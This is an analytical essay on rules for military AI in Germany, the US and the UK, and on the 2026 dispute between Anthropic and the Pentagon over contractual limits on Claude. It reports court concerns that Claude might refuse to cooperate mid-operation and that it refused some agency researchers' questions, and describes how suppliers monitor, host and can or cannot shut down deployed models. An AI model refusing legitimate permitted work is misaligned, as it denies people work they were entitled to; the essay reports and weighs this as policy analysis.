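The lawyers had the most difficulty with the word "exclusively". They noted that an army can still use a system "exclusively" for defence while a civilian body elsewhere uses the same one. This makes sense only if the word describes each use rather than the product. The ministry had wanted an exemption broader than the national security powers member states already hold under the EU treaties. Its lawyers were unsure how far the final text goes beyond those powers, and because the court reads exceptions narrowly,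 they advised officials to justify each case.

The legislators' main reason for the exclusion was that international law is the more suitable framework for lethal force and other military AI. This is persuasive for the decision to attack, where the law of armed conflict has developed rules that a product regulation could not replace. It is less persuasive for the software that analysts use, because the duty to verify targets does not oblige anyone to design software so that its users can notice its mistakes, and the exclusion leaves such design requirements to defence ministries.

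The company also has an incentive to make separate civilian and military versions of its product, because the Act requires it to document the civilian version and design it for oversight but imposes no such duties for a version made only for armies. The German Ethics Council asked developers of widely used technologies to anticipate dual use explicitly when they plan. A developer who followed this advice while training a model to find cattle would ask what an army would need to know before using it to find tanks. The Act does not require the company to share that knowledge with a purely military buyer, so the buyer has to make sharing it a condition of the contract.

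### What the German defence ministry requires

The ministry's policy took effect on 9 April 2026 as document K-9000/102, and the published text is largely based on a classified version. In late May, Deutschlandfunk reported on a ministry document that the specialist service Security Table had obtained. The wording it quoted closely matches this policy, so the two documents are very probably the same. Deutschlandfunk Kultur's *Die Bundeswehr hat jetzt Regeln für autonome Waffensysteme* described the guideline as the ministry's first to regulate autonomous weapons.

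The policy requires officials applying it to enable responsible use of AI without significantly restricting or delaying it, and to consider the risks of not using AI as well as those of using it. The same basic approach to risk management applies to both offices and combat units. Several of the policy's requirements resemble those in Article 14, although the ministry does not have to follow that article for weapons.

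| Article 14 | Ministry policy |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits | People must understand how a weapon works, what it does and how its surroundings affect it |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Staff must be able to check outputs for plausibility and spot faulty proposals |
| Interpret the output correctly | Users must critically assess and interpret results |
| Disregard or reverse the output | People keep control of critical decisions, and AI supports them |
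| Stop the system | Not among the listed conditions for weapons with autonomous functions |
| Two people verify a biometric match | A second pair of eyes when experts validate a system, before anyone uses it |

The ministry covers testing in more detail than Article 14 does. Developers must keep test data separate from training data, and a high-risk model must pass a set of tests without any failures. Specialists who did not work directly on a system must validate it, both initially and after retraining. In critical areas, staff must keep practising without AI.

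The most important omission from the BMVg's list of conditions for human control is the power to stop an attack. The BMVg and France consider control assured when people have suitable training, set and validate the rules of use, fix the mission's objective, target types, duration and area, review the weapon's legality, and take responsibility within a chain of command. The list is explicitly not exhaustive, and people must also be able to monitor the weapon's reliability, but a commander could meet every listed condition and still be unable to call off an attack. The Bundestag's researchers concluded in November that someone generally has to be able to intervene where civilians may appear.

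The ministry writes that human control is not the same as human interaction. It wants people to take part in selecting and engaging targets whenever possible, but deliberately does not require this for every use of a weapon. Less human involvement may be enough in air combat or at sea, far from civilians, than in a city. That is sensible for a frigate under missile attack, but the policy does not specify how much involvement is needed in a city.

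The ministry's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon is even narrower than the French definition of SALA in one respect. The weapon must be intended primarily to apply lethal force solely against people, and must perceive, assess, decide, act rationally, evaluate and learn without any human influence or control. This excludes a munition built to hunt tanks, even if it loses its radio link, and one that hunts soldiers but does not learn. If the Ethics Council is right that machines neither decide nor act, no weapon could meet the definition. The ministry warns in the same document that words such as "learn" and "think" are only a convenient shorthand for data processing.

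In the chapter on ethics, the ministry also says that planners should take account of changes in "normative preferences" in times of crisis and conflict. This may only acknowledge that public opinion shifts in a war. A future official could also use it to argue that a peacetime safeguard is no longer appropriate, although the ministry holds to the law of armed conflict throughout.

Experts disagreed about the German ministry's policy. In Presse Augsburg's *Stegner fordert klarere Regeln für KI-Waffen*, Jutta Weber, who studies technology at Paderborn University, objected that it leaves completely open at what point between finding and attacking a target a person must decide. Frank Sauer praised it as almost a textbook treatment because it does justice to a complex subject. Ralf Stegner, a Social Democrat who heads the Bundestag's arms-control subcommittee, saw evidence of effort but said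 the policy was not yet the "gold standard". Weber's objection holds even if one rule for every weapon would be too crude, because the ministry, like the Dutch ministers before it, left the hard cases undecided.

The government had been no more specific in April, when it answered questions from the far-right party AfD. Its reply, *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026), distinguished weapons with automated functions, weapons with autonomous functions under human control, and fully autonomous weapons beyond human control. The government rejects the last group and seeks an international ban on it, and it wants international rules for weapons with autonomous functions. Asked who would be responsible if a software error led such a system to attack civilians, it replied that a legal assessment is possible only in a concrete case. Guilt does depend on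 the facts, but the Council's five-part relation shows how much a government could say in advance, including which court would hear the case and whether victims could bring a claim.

In November a reporter asked the ministry which weapons with autonomous functions the armed forces use or are buying. According to Berliner Zeitung's *„Atomkrieg aus Versehen“*, the spokesperson named none and did not explain whether a person must authorize each attack or whether authorization before the mission is enough.

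### Shared ideas and demonstrated influence

The Council and the ministry both want AI to support human decisions, responsibility to stay with identifiable people, and staff to keep skills that software might erode. On an ethics page dated 11 August, the Bundeswehr (2026) also says that people should keep making the important decisions, and it attributes this principle to the defence ministry's AI strategy.

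This agreement is weak evidence that the Council influenced anyone, because the same ideas appear in the European guidelines of 2019, NATO's principles and the French committee's advice. Neither the main text of the ministry's policy nor the government's answer of April mentions the Council. The opinion also fails the first of the tests of influence applied to the Dutch and French advice, because parliament requested it and the request did not concern weapons.

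In its policy, the BMVg takes its ethical principles from NATO and its conditions for human control from a declaration that Germany joined in Paris in February 2025. It bases much of its risk management on the AI Act, including for systems that the Act does not cover. On biased algorithms it cites the Data Ethics Commission, which reported to the federal government in 2019, and for ethical reflection it refers readers to researchers at the armed forces' university in Hamburg. Ideas can also influence policy without being cited. Sauer told Industriemagazin that the term "meaningful human control" had largely taken hold among German generals, and he and others had by then been debating autonomous weapons for nearly 20 years.

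The ministry's policy is weak evidence of the Ethics Council's influence, because it requires staff to check whether outputs are plausible, which almost any adviser would recommend. If the ministry had required analysts to justify accepting a machine's recommendation, the Council would be a likely source, because few other bodies have suggested it. The European expert group's influence on the AI Act is documented in the Act itself, and some of the group's ideas have reached German military policy through the Act. There is no comparable record of the Ethics Council influencing the armed forces.

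## Advice and military rules in the United States and the United Kingdom

The German Ethics Council had little visible influence on German military rules. The Defense Innovation Board's influence on American ones is easier to see, because the Pentagon reused most of its wording. After more than a year of consultations, the board approved principles on 31 October 2019 that called for military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The secretary of defense adopted all five principles, with changes, in a memorandum of 21 February 2020. The 2020 wording is now in *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main American rule on autonomous weapons.

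| Principle | Board, October 2019 | Department, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use appropriate judgment and answer for development, deployment, use and outcomes | Personnel use appropriate judgment and care, and answer for development, deployment and use |
| Equitable | Avoid unintended bias that would harm people | Minimise unintended bias |
| Traceable | Technical experts understand the technology | Relevant personnel understand the technology |
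| Reliable | Test the system within a defined domain of use | Test the system within defined uses |
| Governable | Detect and avoid unintended harm; allow human or automated shutdown of systems that escalate or otherwise misbehave | Detect and avoid unintended consequences; be able to shut down systems that misbehave |

The most important change to the "responsible" principle is the removal of the word "outcomes". If a crew follows every procedure and the weapon still hits a bus and kills people, both versions make somebody responsible for using the weapon, but only the board's version clearly makes somebody responsible for the deaths. The change repealed no law, and commanders still answer for war crimes. But a death caused by a software error is often not a crime, so an ethical principle was a sensible place to address it.

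The department's "governable" principle omitted the board's wording on who or what would shut a system down. The board had expressly allowed automatic shutdown, and the department's version seems to allow it too, so neither clearly requires that a person be able to call off an attack. Automatic shutdown works well when a drone strays outside its area, because the drone can measure its position, but it does not help when the drone misidentifies a bulldozer as a tank, because the software detects nothing unusual.

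The idea of appropriate judgment was in the 2012 version of the directive before the board used it. NATO's principles of October 2021, as The Cove quotes them, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The department had added the word "care" when it edited the board's phrase, so NATO probably followed the department's text rather than the board's.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012 and reissued it on 25 January 2023. According to Breaking Defense (2023), it grew from 15 pages to 24 and gained the ethical principles, a flow chart for officials and a working group to support reviews, but no major new limits on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch also thought the revision did not radically change the policy, and called the result inadequate.

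The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems from design to use, whether or not they are lethal. It excludes unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, software that is not a weapon system, and cyber weapons. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of emerging capabilities policy, said cyber weapons were excluded because other policies already governed them, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

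The directive does not define the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that a weapon's design must allow, but its other requirements partly show what the phrase means. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls easily, see the system's status and follow clear procedures to switch functions on and off. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or ask the operator for more input. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

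A munition built to find one model of tank can meet these duties without anyone approving each attack. Suppose a commander learns that enemy tanks are hiding in a valley with no villages. She limits the munition to 20 square kilometres and 40 minutes. Testers have tried it against decoys and jamming, the operator has trained on it, and senior officials have approved it for this kind of target and terrain. The munition finds and destroys a tank that nobody on her side has seen. She and the operator exercised their judgment before launch, and the department may treat that as appropriate. The department could also require a live video link for a valley with villages, but the directive does not oblige it to.

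This approach relies heavily on testing. Testers must examine each system under realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt, and look for unplanned behaviour. After the initial operational tests, they must check that further changes have not weakened critical safety features. Before the armed forces field an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, its developers must also show that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unwanted behaviour. These duties deal with software updates better than a single legal review at purchase.

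The directive is less clear about what a weapon must achieve to pass. It calls for developers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and states that this does not mean the lowest possible risk. It assigns an under secretary to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but contains no thresholds itself. Two reviews might therefore reach different decisions about a munition that raises a false alarm in one in five searches.

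### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Most autonomous weapons that are not for defence need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff decide both times, joined by the under secretary for research for the first approval and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They verify, among other things, that the weapon allows appropriate human judgment, that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. If its algorithms, targets or surroundings later change substantially, the weapon needs new approval.

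| Weapon and use | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Munition sent against a tank formation that an operator chose | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against a missile attack | No | Exempt as local defence against objects |
| Supervised gun that defends an uncrewed ship against drones | No | Exempt as defence of a deployed uncrewed vessel |
| Jammer that selects drones and disrupts their electronics | No | Exempt because it applies no lethal or physical force |
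| Munition that searches for any tank of one model | Yes | Autonomous, with no exemption |
| Supervised gun that selects and fires at soldiers | Yes | The defensive exemptions cover only objects |
| Program that ranks targets at a headquarters | Directive does not apply | Not a weapon system |

Weapons exempt from senior review still have to meet the directive's requirements on human judgment and testing. A crew could turn an exempt munition into one that needs review by using it against any tank of a certain model instead of a chosen formation, which the directive forbids without specific approval. Officials must document why a weapon is exempt. The working group advises a service on whether a weapon needs review, but only if the service asks. Human Rights Watch wanted the department to make clearer who makes that decision.

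In urgent cases, any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The separate duties on design, testing and legal review would remain, but the senior officials would no longer check compliance with them. The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver, so an army that obtained one in the first week of a war could still be relying on it years later, despite having had ample time for a review.

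Outsiders can learn little about how the review works in practice. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through it. Human Rights Watch reports that an official declined to comment on individual systems when asked about this in January 2023. Perhaps the review discouraged the services from proposing such weapons, the exemptions covered everything they wanted, or the reviews were secret. Congress and the public cannot tell which, because they lack even a yearly count of reviews, refusals and waivers.

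### Changes and proposals in 2025 and 2026

The 2023 directive was still in force in June 2026, when President Trump ordered an update. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to complete it and required a review every year after that. No new version appears to have been published by the start of December, so the 2023 text apparently still applied. The sentence ordering the update calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and does not mention human judgment. The update may still keep that phrase, but a weapon can follow a lawful chain of command even when its operator has almost nothing to judge.

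The memorandum also rescinded and replaced the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance, according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026). That guidance very probably included a 2024 framework described in *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026). The framework barred agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

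On 10 June, the US Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the bill omits one senator's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. A president might therefore decide on a launch using a list of targets that AI had chosen.

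For other weapons, the bill would keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" and add firmer conditions. Operators would have to be able to supervise systems and intervene or stop them, with a fail-safe that allows manual control. Systems would have to record the data and logic behind target selection, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. Under a strict reading, the bill could prohibit the munition in the valley if its operator could not contact it after launch, although the 2023 directive may allow it.

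These provisions become law only if both houses pass them and the president signs them. Carrying them out would also require money and staff. The bill would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that the systems work, but the department had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

The Pentagon has meanwhile tried to field autonomous systems faster. Its joint targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026 and not released to the public, suggests that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV. The doctrine also notes serious moral and legal dilemmas and the need for clear ethical guidelines, but contains no such guidelines. On 30 September, Hegseth began Project Agincourt, which is to prepare an autonomous warfare command by 1 October 2027. The command was still a proposal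 when the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* described it. In early December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the project's leaders had set deadlines for the next steps.

A memorandum on counter-drone weapons shows how procedure can favour approval. According to the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which reprints a Pentagon announcement, officials must treat delay as an operational risk and give written reasons for refusing a request to use such weapons. Lawyers should generally finish a review within ten days of receiving the information they need. There is good reason for haste, since drones can kill soldiers while officials wait for paperwork. But an official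 who must justify only refusals has an incentive to approve requests, like the drone officer who files a report only when she aborts an attack.

### British policy, the ethics panel and the Lords

The British Ministry of Defence also began with principles. Its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, sets out five: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The responsibility principle requires clearly defined means of human control throughout a system's life. It also requires accountability for outcomes, which the Pentagon had left out of its principles two years earlier.

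British policy requires context-appropriate human involvement, which people can provide by supervising a weapon in real time or by setting limits on it beforehand. The munition in the valley could therefore comply with British policy too. As in the United States, it is hard to determine how much people must know about the valley before launch. The policy leaves this to case-by-case judgment.

The ministry consulted its AI ethics advisory panel while it developed the principles. The panel brought in outside specialists, but it could only advise, not approve or stop projects. Dutch ministers must answer such advice in public, but the ministry did not have to. This arrangement may encourage frank discussion, but it makes the panel's influence hard to trace. If a member had warned that 20 seconds was too short to check a target, outsiders could not have known whether officials listened.

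A House of Lords committee examined the policy in *Proceed with Caution*, published in December 2023. It accepted that AI could benefit the armed forces, but thought the government had not lived up to its own slogan. It wanted the panel to work more openly and to look at how the forces apply the principles. It also recommended that the government adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, ensure human control throughout their lifespan, and seek a ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications.

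In its February 2024 reply, the government declined to define autonomous weapons. A definition can go out of date or give lawyers something to exploit, as the French definition of SALA shows, but without one the ministry can hardly tell parliament how many autonomous weapons it has or show that each meets its policy. The government also promised that people would always keep political control of nuclear weapons. This promise is narrower than what the committee wanted, because a prime minister could control the decision while relying on an AI system's warning of an attack.

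### Who must do what under JSP 936

Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, turned the principles into instructions for the ministry and the armed forces in November 2024. According to The Cove, the publication's standard is "appropriate human oversight".

Each major defence organisation must appoint a responsible AI senior officer, who answers for how it applies the rules. Project teams must identify a system's ethical risks early, record how they will reduce those risks and review them during the system's life. The more serious the risk, the more senior the person who must accept it. Developers must document and test the system for its intended use, and the forces must train its operators. A new weapon also needs the usual legal review.

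This divides the work more clearly than the 2022 policy did. It could help meet the tracing condition, which requires at least one person who understands a system and accepts responsibility for it. But a senior officer with 40 projects may accept responsibility for all of them and understand only a few. The ministry could prevent this by naming a person for each system who has seen its test results and has the authority to withdraw it.

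The publication binds the ministry's own staff but is not an Act of Parliament. The ministry writes the rules, applies them and decides whether a project has complied. The American services are in a similar position under Directive 3000.09, although the proposed defence bill would give Congress a larger role.

### Flexible judgment or a requirement of control

The argument for flexible standards is that weapons differ widely. The right amount of human involvement in defending against incoming rockets would be far too little for a strike on a building in a city. Requiring that someone be able to stop every attack might also outlaw defensive systems that at least 30 countries used, by one count from 2015. The law of armed conflict itself contains open standards, such as the duty to take "all feasible precautions". Many commanders would rather use their own judgment than follow a rule that a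 diplomat wrote for a different war.

DiNapoli, an American army lawyer writing in a Georgetown law journal, argues that the Pentagon should nevertheless require meaningful human control wherever it uses AI in targeting. He would first drop the "loop" terminology, because a person who isn't paying attention still counts as "in the loop." The terminology also directs attention to the operator and away from the designers. In 2017, the American destroyer John S. McCain collided with a tanker and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain. Safety investigators found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system, which could let another station take over control, had made the crew's errors more likely.

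DiNapoli considers control generally meaningful if a human "maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". People can exercise it as designers and testers, as operators, or as supervisors, and less involvement in one role requires more in another. His example is C-RAM, an American gun that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds. Its operator usually has only a moment to certify a target. He argues that people can keep meaningful control even in its fully automatic mode because engineers programmed and tested the criteria for firing. He compares the engineers to a father who can let his own child walk ahead because he has taught her to stop at the road, but has to hold on to a neighbour's child.

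DiNapoli's best argument concerns software that proposes targets. In 2020 the American army tested three linked systems. One combined sensor data, another recognised threats and produced coordinates, and the third matched targets with weapons. Directive 3000.09 did not cover them because none was a weapon system. A requirement of control over targeting as a whole would cover all three. It would also give an inspector grounds to object to an analyst who approves names in 20 seconds, because DiNapoli counts an operator's involvement as meaningful only if the operator has real understanding and the ability to decide.

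DiNapoli's requirement is looser than it sounds. He rejects a general requirement that humans be able to intervene, although three of the four definitions he compares include one, and he considers the vagueness of "meaningful" a strength. He also believes that the United States already follows the standard in practice, because its official aim is for machines to carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. If he is right, adopting the phrase would change little for weapons that the directive already covers. The munition in the valley could meet his standard as easily as it could meet the Pentagon's.

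DiNapoli uses the example of an autonomous Reaper drone to show why war needs human mercy. The drone follows enemy fighters through a city and fires when few civilians are near. The attack is lawful, but it might have killed no civilians if the drone had waited one more block. Yet the drone might satisfy his own definition, because its designers could have understood and shaped its behaviour through careful testing. If a person must have the chance to delay an attack, the standard has to require that chance explicitly, at least in cities.

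DiNapoli compares meaningful control to the "reasonable person" standard in negligence law, which is also vague but works. It works largely because courts apply it to thousands of cases and publish their reasons, so people learn what it requires. Nobody publishes comparable decisions about weapon reviews. A vague military standard can therefore stay vague, as "appropriate levels of human judgment" has since 2012.

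Whether a weapon or procedure can fail the test matters more than whether the test requires "judgment" or "control". The Senate committee's draft combines the approaches by adding a few fixed minimums to a flexible phrase. Its requirement to allow intervention may be too strict for a weapon used far from civilians, but an exception could solve that. The requirement to keep records of target selection needs no exception, because a frigate under attack can store its data as easily as a headquarters can.

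## Suppliers' conditions on military use of general-purpose AI

Directive 3000.09 and JSP 936 bind the ministries and forces that use military AI, not the companies that build it, and the EU's AI Act doesn't cover AI used exclusively for military purposes. A company that wants to limit what an army does with its language model therefore has to write the limit into a contract or train it into the model. In 2026 the American developer Anthropic insisted on two such limits, and the Pentagon excluded it from defence contracts as a risk to national security.

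### From the developer to the analyst

The developer of a model trains it to refuse some requests and sells access to it. Armies often buy that access through a contractor or cloud company, which runs the model on approved servers. Another company may then build the model into its own software. The Maven targeting system, for example, has used Anthropic's Claude.

| Step | Ordinary commercial service | Claude Gov, the version for national-security users |
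|---|---|---|
| Built-in refusals | Anthropic trains the model to refuse some requests | The model appears to refuse fewer |
| Usage policy | Customers promise not to use the model in certain ways | Customers make fewer promises, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them |
| Monitoring | Software detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene | Software records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see them and the software blocks nothing |
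| Hosting | Anthropic can close an account | Anthropic cannot read prompts, alter the model or shut it down |
| Integration | Anthropic may know which program sends the requests | Anthropic does not see what people do with the answers |

Most of the details about Claude Gov come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court relied largely on a declaration by an Anthropic executive, which the government did not rebut. By this account, a deployed Claude model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic must train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it in operations. A supplier might still hide a behaviour that the tests miss, but it could not switch the model off during an attack.

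OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says it kept more technical control. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Defense Department, the company says it supplies its models only through the cloud. It says it also runs and updates its own classifiers, which are programs that look for forbidden uses, and has security-cleared staff "in the loop". Here the phrase means that OpenAI's engineers and researchers assist the government, not that they approve attacks.

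Suppliers can also restrict who gets an account. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), Anthropic offers its cybersecurity model Claude Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's cloud for American government work, but only to public-sector teams that pass its verification programme. Verifying a team does not establish what its members will later ask the model to do.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

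American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic and three other companies won Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed uses including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while those limits were in force.

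In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company endangers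 national security and the second implies that it is essential to it.

Amodei (2026) publicly refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons may one day prove critical for national defence, but that today's models are not reliable enough to power them. Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable, but the department had not accepted. He objected to surveillance because the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

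The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded in court that no statute supported the contractor ban. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day as the order and the designation.

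The Pentagon had not announced any plan to do what Anthropic prohibited. In February its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to the radio station WFMD. The dispute was mainly over whether a supplier could write such limits into a contract.

On 2 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the risk assessment, which called the company an unacceptable threat. Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

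### Two courts, two answers

Because Hegseth had used two different laws, Anthropic brought two cases on 9 March.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early order | Blocked the measures on 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
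| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Must the supplier threaten sabotage? | Yes | No, a reasonable concern about the risk is enough |
| Retaliation for public criticism? | Yes | No |

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court in its April order weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Department of War obtains vital AI during a war.

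The D.C. Circuit's September ruling accepted the Department of War's fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cost lives. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the judges relied on two pieces of evidence: Claude had turned down questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had claimed that its terms ruled out a possible operation. The dissenting judge thought FASCSA, the 2018 act, also required malicious intent.

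Both pieces of evidence look weaker in the Californian record. The refusals occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In a comment to a software vendor, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation, and Amodei then told the department that the company had no objection. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The appeals court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory issue updates, which is true of every company that supplies a language model.

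The designation under the 2018 act still stood at the start of December. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request. Morse (2026) writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

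Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon had meanwhile planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by that month. Other parts of the government can still buy from the company because the California ruling went against the wider ban.

### What the terms require

Harris and Cho report that Google, xAI and six other companies had agreed by 1 May to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems. Hegseth's January order covers every contract for AI services, so the companies' agreements should contain the department's standard clause, whether or not they also set further limits.

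| Question | Anthropic's terms before the dispute | OpenAI's contract | Standard clause, which Google and xAI should have |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may the department do? | Many things, including intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations | Anything lawful | Anything lawful |
| May the model direct autonomous weapons? | Not for lethal autonomous warfare | Not independently, where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | Yes, if lawful |
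| May the department use it to watch Americans? | Not for mass surveillance | Not for intentional domestic surveillance, including with data bought from companies | Yes, if lawful |
| Must a person approve each use of force? | No express rule | Only where law or policy already requires it | Only where the law requires it |

The standard clause adds no requirement for human control beyond existing law, which binds the department whether or not a contract mentions it. OpenAI asked the government to offer OpenAI's terms to every supplier. If Google accepted them, it gained a limit on surveillance but no general requirement that a person approve the use of force.

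OpenAI's public promise is broader than its contract. In July it stated that its Pentagon contracts allow "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The contract prohibits this only where existing rules require human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, so a government lawyer could argue that the prohibition does not apply to a munition that searches a valley for tanks.

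OpenAI replies that its contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change could not loosen the limits. But in the wording it has published, the directive's date appears in the sentence on testing, not in the one on human control. This could matter if the update Trump ordered in June weakens the directive.

The company also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself, which a cloud-only contract does not permit. This argument works for a munition that has lost its radio link. But a cloud model could still control a drone that stays connected, or run in headquarters software that chooses targets and sends the coordinates straight to a launcher.

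Anthropic's prohibition was firmer because it did not depend on the department's own policy, but it was also narrow. Amodei called partially autonomous weapons "vital" and used "fully autonomous" to mean weapons that take people out of the loop entirely. An analyst who spent 20 seconds on each target that Claude had ranked would still be in the loop, so neither company's limit on weapons restricts that practice. Yet such rushed approval is a more immediate danger than a language model that fires by itself.

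### Who should set the limits

Voters can remove a president but not the board of an AI company. If each supplier set its own list of forbidden operations, commanders would have to keep track of which tasks each model could be used for. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that the Californian court gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates in operations.

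Michael gave an example in a court declaration. He said Anthropic's leaders told the department at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. If they meant this literally, the department was right to reject it, because a crew facing incoming missiles cannot wait for a company's permission. Anthropic wrote in early March that it had never wanted a part in operational decisions and that its limits concerned broad areas of use.

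The democratic argument would be stronger if elected legislators had set the limits. Under "any lawful use", the limits on autonomous weapons come largely from a directive that the department wrote and can change. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would move some of those decisions to Congress, and OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses.

Suppliers also deserve to be heard, because they have seen their models fail in tests. Manufacturers often decline to sell a product for a job it cannot do safely, and the customer is free to go elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier. Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, told the appeals court that no company can keep its safety commitments "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk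 designation". MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their brief.

This argument supports Anthropic's refusal on weapons better than its refusal on surveillance. The company knows how reliable Claude is, but it knows much less about a particular weapon, its sensors and the ground it will search. A condition that the department could meet, such as a maximum error rate in realistic tests, would have made better use of the company's knowledge of Claude than a flat prohibition. Amodei complained that the law on surveillance is out of date. Anthropic may refuse to take part for that reason, but its engineers have no special authority on what the law should be.

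A company's right to refuse doesn't prevent the government from buying from somebody else. The Californian court held that the department could choose any supplier it liked but could not punish one for its views. That seems right, though it may settle less than either side hopes. One supplier's refusal changes little if another capable supplier accepts the government's terms, as OpenAI's agreement showed within hours. But a few companies would be making defence policy if every capable supplier refused.

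### Enforcing a clause without seeing the use

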